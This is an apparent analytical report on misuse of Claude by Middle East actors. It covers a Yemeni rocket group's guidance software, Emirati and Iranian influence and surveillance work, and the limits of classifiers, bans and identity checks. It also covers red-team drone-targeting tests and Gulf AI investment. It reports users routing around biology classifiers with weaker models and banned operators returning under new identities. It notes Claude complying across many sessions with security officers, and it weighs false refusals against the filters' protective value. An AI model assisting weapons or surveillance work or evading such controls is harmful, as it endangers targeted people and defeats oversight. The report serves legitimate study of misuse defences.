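Classifiers work better when the subject is unusual. One researcher in a region where Claude isn't supported spent weeks using it to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The biological classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher had to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were too weak for expert-level biology. Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical.

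Even in biology, the classifier did little to stop researchers from redesigning toxins, because Anthropic had built it mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons. The company concluded that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm in fields where no one can reliably identify the user's intent. Flight software poses the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because civilian engineers write so much of it.

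Anthropic has also published a much better figure for its classifiers. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) from 86% to 4.4%, according to a company statement repeated in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). Two kinds of attack still worked. The figure is a poor guide to the Yemeni case, where part of the difficulty was that a request could look entirely permissible.

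Classifiers also help only where the company runs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological weapons filters on traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. None of the Middle East cases involved this gap, but it shows that a good filter can fail for organisational reasons.

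### When the purpose was plain

Some of what got through came from users who didn't hide their intent. The Emirati operator stated the mission in a doctrine file, the Iranian propagandists named their institutions, and the MEK-linked users told their agent to pose as a real person.

In these cases, much of the evidence was in the text Claude was reading. Some individual tasks were still ambiguous, since a press officer may legitimately write a speech for someone else or plan a campaign. But Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids front organisations that mislead the public, and an instruction to impersonate a living activist is hard to interpret as innocent.

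Anthropic came closest to acknowledging this kind of failure in its account of three linked Chinese operations. It wrote that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" there and that in one operation Claude had complied across many sessions without intervention. It offered no similar explanation for the Emirati or MEK-linked campaigns. Better recognition of what users openly said might have stopped some of the work in those campaigns, even without a new way to link sessions.

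### What a ban achieves

The effect of a ban depends on whether the user's work can continue without Claude. The MEK-linked agent, the "Deadshot" persona, S2T's sorting of social media posts and the conversations with people in Syria all needed a model for each new piece of output. A ban stopped that work immediately, at least until the users switched to another company's model. Switching would not be difficult for the Emirati operator, whose doctrine file is only text.

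A ban doesn't stop finished software from working. The Yemeni group still has its offline simulation toolkit, and the Qom unit's browser add-on can collect names without Claude. But a banned group does lose Claude's help with maintaining its software. The Qom unit will probably need someone to repair its add-on, because social networks often redesign their pages, which can break an add-on that reads them. A flight simulator goes out of date more slowly because the physics doesn't change.

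Banned users may also come back. The operator of the platform for virus researchers was developing it again within weeks of the ban, using subscriptions under new identities. The platform also sent biology questions to more permissive models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba switched to a second pool.

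Most of the Middle East groups were far smaller than Alibaba, but the Iranian spyware developer used free accounts, which cost almost nothing to replace. Anthropic did not report that any of the Middle East users had returned. It would know only if it recognised them, so it turns the habits of banned users into new detection rules.

The timing of detection therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic caught S2T's platform at the pilot stage, with no evidence yet of its use against real targets. It caught the Yemeni group only after a test firing and the Emirati operator after hundreds of sessions. Anthropic did not publish when these users opened their accounts, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. For comparison, a Russian team's work on a drone swarm lasted at most about three and a half months, since it began in mid-May 2026 and the threat report's coverage ended in August.

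Sharing information can help others address problems that remain after a ban. A social media company can remove the Emirati operator's fake accounts, and a navy can change habits that the handbooks exposed. Anthropic did not say what the recipients did with its findings.

### Changes in 2026

Anthropic said in the September threat report that it had recently launched new classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. This change is the most relevant to the Yemeni case. Anthropic published no test results for the classifiers, although it could run them on the group's old conversations and report what share they would have blocked.

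Anthropic also said its systems can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country. Accounts that fail the check lose access. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) had already described the checks in April, so they were not a response to the cases.

Users must show a physical, government-issued ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. The check makes it harder for a banned person to return under a fake name. It can't show what someone intends to do, and an Emirati official or an employee of the Istanbul company could pass it with a genuine passport. Anthropic did not say whether it had asked any of the users in the Middle East cases for ID.

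The largest change came in November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

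Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had separately postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next frontier system from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the model. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

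The release pause doesn't affect those models either. People in the Middle East cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so someone with similar plans could still try the current versions. The pause is more useful against future misuse, because a gap in the filters matters more when the model is more capable. Anthropic's tests show models getting steadily better at simulated weapons tasks, such as engineering a drone to hit a moving target. Amodei did not say which kinds of misuse the classifiers were missing.

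Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons depends on what protections developers build and how they test them. By that standard, the missing test results for the weapons classifiers are a significant gap.

### The cost of stricter filters

Anthropic could block more of this work by refusing anything that resembles it, but most of the people affected would be innocent. As a hypothetical example, suppose users send a million requests about flight control, 100 of them from a weapons programme. A filter that catches 95 of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would also block about 10,000 harmless requests, more than a hundred for each dangerous one it caught. The same problem arises whenever dangerous use is rare.

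Those 10,000 requests would come from people such as drone makers and students in university rocket clubs. Stricter rules on open-source intelligence would hamper journalists who track warships. A filter that blocked censorship-circumvention pages because of the Iranian spyware would also block people building real ones for Iranians. According to Blockchain.News, Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers had raised its costs and the number of harmless requests Claude refused.

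Identity checks and regional blocks also create problems for legitimate users. An Iranian dissident abroad may not want to give a passport and a photograph to an American company's contractor. A refugee may have no valid document at all. Anthropic lets people appeal against a ban, and says it uses the identity data only to confirm who someone is and to meet legal obligations. But an ordinary engineer in Yemen has no such appeal against the regional block, and can't legitimately use Claude for work on a water pump or a solar panel.

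For biology, Anthropic favours giving the most sensitive capabilities only to users it has vetted, and keeping enough data to spot misuse. A similar arrangement for weapons-related engineering would spare many established companies and universities from false alarms. It would be harder on independent engineers and hobbyists, who have no institution to vouch for them. It would also require Anthropic to keep and examine more of what its customers write, because the company can recognise a missile programme spread over dozens of sessions only if it has kept the records.

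## How much did Claude add, and can Anthropic's account be checked?

Claude saved its users a lot of skilled work, but nobody has measured how much. Anthropic could see what people did with Claude but had to estimate what they would have managed without it. Outsiders can check parts of the propaganda and surveillance cases against public posts and earlier investigations, but almost nothing about the rocket group or the handbooks on US naval forces.

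### Measuring uplift

Anthropic judges uplift, the difference AI made to a user, by speed, scale and depth. On speed, it reported that Claude drafted a complete grant application for risky virus research in about an hour. On scale, a Chinese unit that monitors religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office but produced thousands of investigations a month. Depth is harder to pin down, but a good example is the operator who approached people in Syria without knowing Arabic, because extra time alone wouldn't have helped that person write in Syrian dialect.

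These examples describe what people did with AI, but measuring uplift requires comparing that with what they could have done without it. Researchers could give the same task to two similar teams, let only one of them use Claude, and compare the results. Anthropic published no trial of this kind for the weapons or surveillance cases.

The closest Anthropic has come to measuring how much Claude added is a risk score for hackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a scale of 0 to 100 to score 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, choosing those with enough detail about what the user had done. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who built working malware but had no known victim can still score highly. The score helps investigators decide whom to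 look at first, but the researchers acknowledged that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found only a weak link between a user's technical skill and the rest of the score, which suggests dangerous help isn't limited to experts. Anthropic anonymised the data, so outsiders can't rescore the accounts.

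### The rocket group without Claude

The group in Yemen had at least three alternatives to Claude: free software, hired engineers and another AI model.

The project already used free software, and open-source autopilots usually come with manuals, user forums and simulators. The group still needed people who could adapt the code to a phone-class computer and a rocket, but a patient hobbyist could learn to do some of that. Claude may therefore have sped up the work on the guided rocket rather than made it possible.

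Engineers could have done all of the programming and would have been better at spotting a mechanical fault. But a weapons group has to find them, pay them and trust them with its secrets, and air strikes had already killed some of the Houthis' technical experts. For example, if the software would have taken three programmers six months, Claude could have replaced up to 18 months of one person's work. Anthropic didn't give the figures needed for a real estimate, such as how many people were on the team or how long they used Claude.

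The third option, another AI model, matters most for judging the bans. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a group has one, no company can cut it off. Anthropic found that at least one other weapons developer, a Chinese researcher building electronic-warfare software, ran their own model on an internal network alongside Claude. How much a banned group loses depends on how far such models lag behind Claude.

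### Tests of targeting and drone software

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which Anthropic published on the same day as the threat report, compares Claude with open-weight models from China, mainly Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, ran the comparison.

One test resembled the work that the Iranian security units and S2T wanted from Claude. The team generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. In 200 tasks, the models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people were worth watching. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes. Kimi K3 roughly matched the best models at linking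 accounts on easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when people had hidden the links better.

The models also guessed where people had taken 6,000 real photographs, using only what was visible in each picture. In another test, they read a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users and guessed where the person lived. For 135 users, at least one of six models guessed within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had revealed where they lived by naming something like a street or a university dormitory, and the team thought 23 were mostly lucky guesses.

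In the weapons tests, the models wrote software for a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. In one test, the drone had to fly into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. After each launch, the model saw how close the drone had come and could change its code. The team varied how the vehicle moved, what it looked like and what surrounded it, and gave each model 540 launches across nine settings. In another test, the drone dropped objects onto a target.

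| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs (median error) | 37 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating homes from posts (median error) | 20 km | 22 km | 31 km | 26 km |
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured car | 70% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hitting the vehicle, all nine settings | 13% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Drops within 5 m, stationary target | 92% | Nearly all | 92% | 83% |
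| Drops within 5 m, weaving target in gusty wind | 4% | 28% | Almost none | Almost none |

The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about locating street scenes, have a median error of 151 km. This is a rough comparison, because they work from different pictures and can look around the scene.

The gap between models was much smaller for finding people than for guiding drones. Kimi K3 located 16.7% of the photographs to within a kilometre, and Opus 5 located 18%. But when the drone had to hit a moving car, Opus 5 succeeded in 47% of launches and Kimi K3 in under 2%. Someone who lost access to Claude could therefore replace it more easily for profiling people than for writing guidance software.

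#### From a simulated drone to a real rocket

The simulated camera and scenery were far simpler than a real battlefield, and a slow quadcopter handles very differently from a rocket. But the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and the people in the threat report had both. Anthropic therefore described the results as a lower bound.

The team also wrote that it did not measure uplift directly. No engineers took the drone tests, either alone or with Claude. An 80% hit rate against a parked car shows that Opus 5 can write working guidance software for an easy target, but not how much sooner a group like the one in Yemen would have finished with Claude's help.

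Anthropic did not say which model the group used, and the tests also show why that matters. Across the nine settings, Opus 5 hit the vehicle in about 108 of its 540 launches and Sonnet 5 in about four. If the group relied on a model like Sonnet 5, it could have switched to Kimi K3 and lost little. If it used one like Opus 5, the ban hurt it much more.

None of the targeting tests closely matches the naval case. The team tried to find people in large cities and left the tracking of moving targets in remote places for later research.

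### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has not released the full conversations. The threat report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story on WDBO, but Anthropic chose which snippets to show.

The influence campaigns are the easiest to check because propaganda has to appear in public. Anthropic gave the date and hashtag of the Emirati campaign's posts about Sudan, and listed account names and websites for the MEK-linked network. It also said the Istanbul company's fake news site was registered on 10 May 2026, which anyone can look up. In a Russian case, it found a post from the state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly. Outsiders can see such posts but have to take Anthropic's word for the match because they can't see what Claude wrote.

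Other investigators independently found parts of some operations. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method hackers were using to steal data and spread malware through hotel Wi-Fi, which it named CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic saw the Russia-linked espionage group using the same method. A tip from researchers at INPACT, who run the project All Eyes on Wagner, led Anthropic to the Russian campaign in the Central African Republic. Among the Middle East cases, only S2T has a comparable outside investigation, by Forbidden Stories.

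Anthropic described traces that the spyware aimed at Iranians leaves on a computer and how it behaves on a network. A security company could search for these. Finding the spyware on someone's computer would confirm that it exists and that it reached a victim, which Anthropic could not establish.

The rocket case offers nothing similar, because Anthropic gave no date or place for the launch, so nobody can look for it in satellite images. In the naval case, Anthropic described the kinds of equipment whose flaws the user had researched, but did not publish the handbooks. It may have had good reasons to withhold these details, since a handbook could help the next attacker and a launch date could reveal how governments track the group. Many news outlets reported both cases, but they relied on the same document, so their coverage doesn't corroborate Anthropic's account.

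Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's performance. They don't know how many requests its safeguards blocked in Yemen, how long each account was active, or how many similar groups Anthropic missed.

### How sure Anthropic is about who did it

Investigators usually attribute online activity in steps. They work out which accounts belong together, then where the users are, whom they work for and who gave the orders. Shared servers can link two accounts, but learning who gave an order usually takes documents or an informant, so investigators can be sure of the early steps and still know very little about the last one.

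A confidence level describes how good the evidence for a judgement is. It isn't a probability, and a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. The level applies only to the claim it accompanies. In a Chinese case about monitoring dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients.

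Likewise, in the Emirati case, Anthropic expressed high confidence that the activity was linked to UAE officials, but not necessarily that they directed it. Anthropic gave no confidence level for its statements about who was behind the rocket group and the naval handbooks.

### Anthropic's interests

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's threat reports dates from November 2025. CyberScoop reported at the time that Anthropic had announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against at least 30 organisations. A critic quoted by the technology news site The Stack said that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". Such reports normally list the attackers' tools, internet addresses and phishing emails so that others can check their own networks, but the critic found none of these in Anthropic's report.

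Other experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence and played down the human role, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, argued that the attackers hadn't invented anything new.

Anthropic's 2026 report partly addresses this complaint by listing technical traces for several of the hacking and influence cases. The complaint still applies to the Yemeni and naval cases, which got the most alarming headlines.

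Sceptics also point to Anthropic's commercial motives. DRJ, a publication about business continuity, argued that Anthropic had turned its safety warnings into "the ultimate capability signal". By this reasoning, customers who read that Claude can do missile engineers' work also learn that it's good at engineering. WDBO reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026), some experts had already complained that years of industry marketing had persuaded the US government to use AI for high-stakes tasks.

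Anthropic has policy interests too. The Frontier Red Team ended its account of the drone tests by arguing that democracies should protect their lead in computer chips and calling for urgent research on making open-weight models safer. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, competes with Anthropic, and CyberScoop reported that it is one of the Chinese labs Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. This is a reason to want someone outside Anthropic to repeat the tests, though it doesn't mean the results are wrong.

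#### The cost of disclosure

Looking dangerous has also hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos prompted the decision (*Scoop*, 2026). The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. If Anthropic cared only about sales, it would have had good reason not to disclose that a rocket group got past its safeguards.

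The timing was also awkward. Combs (2026) noted in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that the release followed several high-profile incidents that had raised public safety concerns. Two days before the release, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation over what he saw as reckless AI development. Publishing then could make Anthropic look responsible, but it also gave critics more material.

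Both arguments have some force, but they apply to different claims. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that its safeguards had let weapons work through or that Claude had complied with Chinese security officers for many sessions, so those admissions are fairly credible. Its descriptions of how much Claude accomplished deserve more caution because they also advertise the product. The statement that the rocket group used Claude in place of software engineers is an admission that also promotes Claude's abilities.

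Two outside experts read the report before its release, according to The New York Times. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the findings "chilling examples" of biological weapons developers using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they were real-world evidence for an existing concern. Both were commenting on the biology cases, and neither is reported to have examined the underlying conversations. No missile engineer or Iran specialist seems to have publicly vouched for the Middle East cases.

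Basu wrote that AI labs are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies". Like an intelligence agency, Anthropic makes judgements from secret material, but no legislature or inspector can routinely demand to see it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that it was uncomfortable for companies to make such far-reaching judgements without democratic oversight. He was talking about what counts as safe use of AI, but attribution raises the same problem. An independent reviewer with access to the conversations could settle many of the open questions without making the conversations public.

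### Iranian users of ChatGPT and Gemini

Anthropic wrote that this kind of misuse is "not just a Claude problem". The claim suits Anthropic, but its competitors' reports support it, especially on Iran.

In February 2025 OpenAI banned five ChatGPT accounts that had produced posts and articles for two known Iranian influence operations, according to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025). Microsoft had earlier identified one of the operations and named it STORM-2035. That operation had survived a ban in August 2024, and by June 2025 its operators had returned again. They instructed ChatGPT in Persian to write short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as residents of the target countries posted on X. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) lists US, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics among the topics.

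Google's best-known Iranian case is the hacking group APT42. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reported that the group used AI to look for official email addresses in the last quarter of 2025. Ynetnews' *Google* reported that by September 2026 APT42 had expanded its use of language models, including Google's Gemini. Investigators believe APT42 is connected to the Revolutionary Guards, which is a more specific attribution than Anthropic's "Iran-nexus" label for the users who profiled Israelis and compiled the naval handbooks.

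The companies have described the benefit to attackers differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote in October that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. A month later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The tracker's May edition (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use.

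Part of the disagreement comes from the dates, since the models improved quickly. The companies may also define "a new ability" differently. Guidance software like the kind Claude wrote has existed for decades, but it could still be a new ability for a group in Yemen that had no one to program it.

People also use more than one model for the same project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used several, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Each AI company sees only the part of such a project that passes through its own product. Anthropic may therefore credit Claude with work that another model did, or miss the most important step because the user did it elsewhere.

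OpenAI and Google seem to have published much less about Yemen and the Gulf than about Iran, so the rocket group and the Emirati campaign have no obvious counterparts in their reports. This is only weak evidence that such users prefer Claude, because OpenAI also accepts users in Yemen, and a request about flight software would look no more suspicious to OpenAI than it did to Anthropic.

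## What are Middle East governments spending on AI, and what ties them to Anthropic?

Companies and funds linked to the governments of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have announced or raised about $100 billion for AI. Much of the money is still unspent, and part of it comes from private investors. Two of the funds, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, own shares in Anthropic.

Al-Monitor was therefore right that the region's governments are putting billions into AI, but some of the best-known figures are only plans.

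| Project or fund | Sum | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus | $30 billion | Under construction |
| MGX's first fund | $49 billion | Committed by investors; partly spent, on 14 companies |
| Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $2.6 billion in cash | Deal completed; cash due during 2026 |
| Loans to Humain for chips and power lines | Up to $667 million | Signed |
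| Humain's search for other investors | $2.5 billion | Sought |
| Partnership of Qai (Qatar) and Brookfield | $20 billion | Announced |
| Qatari national fund that supports the partnership | $2.5 billion | Announced |

These sums come to about $105 billion, excluding the money Humain is still seeking. The total is only a rough guide to government spending, because MGX invests much of its fund abroad and the announced value of a partnership can include loans and other companies' money.

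### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Companies usually describe the size of an AI data centre by how much electricity it can use, because its chips need so much. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The UAE's planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have a capacity of five gigawatts. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimated that it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

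President Donald Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the project in May 2025. It was part of a wider agreement between the two governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the work. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

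The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster. G42's partners include OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, should come online in 2026. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described that capacity as expected.

Abu Dhabi's other main vehicle is MGX, an investment firm that G42 founded with Mubadala, one of the emirate's state funds. MGX's first fund beat its target by $4 billion, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) notes that Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors for the first time to raise the fund.

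MGX spends heavily outside the UAE. It co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI. These totals include all investors, so MGX's own contribution to OpenAI was much smaller than $122 billion. MGX also bought Aligned Data Centers with partners, and it plans up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French AI developer Mistral.

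### Humain in Saudi Arabia and Qai in Qatar

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which invests the state's wealth, launched Humain in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, sells computing services and develops Allam, an AI model for Arabic. The state oil company, Aramco, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The Public Investment Fund kept the other 51%. The deal brings Humain new cash, but the Saudi state owns most of Aramco, so the money largely moves from one state company to another.

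A week later, Humain signed two loans with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, as reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines for as much as one gigawatt, 40 times what those chips would use. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interpreted this as a bet that power connections will become harder to get than chips. The loans turned just over half of the financing in a non-binding January agreement into contracts.

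Humain wants to have three gigawatts by 2030, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah described plans for more than six gigawatts, without that deadline. If Humain paid as much per gigawatt as the backers of Stargate UAE, three gigawatts would cost about $90 billion, roughly 35 times the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is contributing.

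Humain therefore needs outside money and paying customers. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public while the kingdom restrained its spending, and that it could struggle to find customers. As of September, Humain had not announced the sale's timetable or size, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). It has found at least one large customer, an unnamed US company. In October, Humain expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for that company (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

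Qatar's national AI company, Qai, has announced a $20 billion partnership with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield (Blake, *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). The Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, buys stakes in foreign AI companies. In July 2026 it joined a $1 billion funding round for the US chip company SambaNova (Gulf Times, *QIA participates in SambaNova's $1bn Series E funding round*, 2026).

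### Income, influence and domestic capability

The Gulf governments want income that doesn't depend on oil and gas. Al-Eqtisadiah called data centres central to that aim and said Saudi Arabia and the UAE had promoted themselves to AI developers as reliable places with plenty of land and energy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. In effect, the UAE would use its cheap power to run AI models and sell the results abroad.

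Investment can also bring influence. MGX owns shares in three competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic* pointed out that many people in the industry regard backing one of these companies as taking sides. Because MGX has invested in all three, it will own part of whichever one comes to dominate, if any does. Each company also has a reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi.

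The governments also want AI for their own ministries and companies. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Oracle is a partner in the project, so his claim is partly a sales pitch. Aramco plans to use Humain's services in its industrial operations.

### What the United States asked for in return for chips

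The best chips for training and running AI come mostly from Nvidia, and the US government controls their export. In the Gulf, it has worried mainly that China could obtain the chips or rent time on them. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in exchange for chips and other advanced technology. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

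The bargain gives the UAE a level of access to chips that few countries have, and gives the United States investment and a partner with fewer links to its main rival. The United States also has leverage for as long as the UAE wants new chips. A data centre keeps working if deliveries stop, but it gradually becomes less competitive because faster chips come out every year or two.

Compliance with a ban on AI ties is harder to check than a shipment of chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but a customer can rent those chips over the internet through a company registered in a third country. Anthropic's regional block on Claude has a similar weakness.

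### Foreign models in Gulf data centres

A government can own a data centre without controlling the models that run in it. The models the Gulf states most want come from American companies, and both those companies and the US government can change the terms or withdraw access. Washington put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and a ministry that had built its services around either model would have had reason to worry.

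Humain's Allam is one answer to this dependence. Another is to download an open-weight model, but most of the best ones are Chinese, and using a Chinese model would be politically awkward for the UAE after its promise to Washington.

Independence would also remove a check on misuse. Anthropic was able to discover the covert Emirati campaign and ban the account only because the operator used Claude. If officials ran their own model in a data centre they controlled, no foreign company would see the work or be able to stop it. The same would apply to surveillance platforms like the one S2T was apparently building for Gulf customers. Most uses of a national AI system would be ordinary, such as answering questions about visas, but outsiders would have little way to detect any misuse.

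### Data centres within range of missiles

Soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the strikes damaged three data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, where Amazon Web Services rents out computing power to other businesses. In September Amazon was still reporting disruption to its services in the region.

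In April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target. It showed a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. US troops are stationed at the base, which had come under attack.

A data centre is an easier target than a warship because it doesn't move. An attacker needs to find it only once, and a large building site shows up in satellite images. The UAE is within reach of the Houthis' missiles, but hitting a specific building from Yemen takes good guidance software, which the group in Yemen was trying to write with Claude.

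#### Changes to the Abu Dhabi plan

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the attacks started. Six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus of 26 square km.

The first phase will probably stay where it is, with extra protection. For the rest, officials have considered:

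- building some facilities underground
- putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast
- adding interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles
- using blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling

Spreading the data centres out limits what one missile can destroy, but it gives the air defences more places to protect. It also suits running a finished model better than training a large one, because training requires many chips to constantly exchange results, so engineers prefer to keep them close together. A finished model can answer users' questions from several sites without much trouble.

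Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. Both statements could be true if the builders are going ahead with Stargate UAE and redesigning only the later phases.

Al-Eqtisadiah reported that work in Abu Dhabi had continued after state-backed companies took steps to protect staff at the height of the war. It also reported that Humain said its construction was on schedule. The harm to the Gulf's reputation may last longer than the damage to buildings. Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens. Companies can build their next data centres in other countries, and insurers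 and lenders will probably charge more for a data centre near an air base that Iran has attacked.

### How Gulf investors came to own part of Anthropic

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024. That year, Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, bought $50 million of Anthropic shares from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. He now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The purchase was private, and the money did not go to Anthropic.

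The company's policy changed in July 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The magazine WIRED obtained the message. The largest investments known to have followed are these:

- **February 2026:** MGX co-led a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The Qatar Investment Authority also took part, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Anthropic raises $30 Billion funding at $380 billion valuation*.
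- **May 2026:** Anthropic (2026) listed MGX among the significant investors in its next round, of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The Qatari fund invested again (Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*).
- **November 2026:** MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

Reports differ on which Middle Eastern investors held stakes in Anthropic before the February round. EnterpriseAM called the Qatar Investment Authority the only known one, overlooking Sajwani. Varghese wrote that MGX also held a stake by then, but gave no date for the investment.

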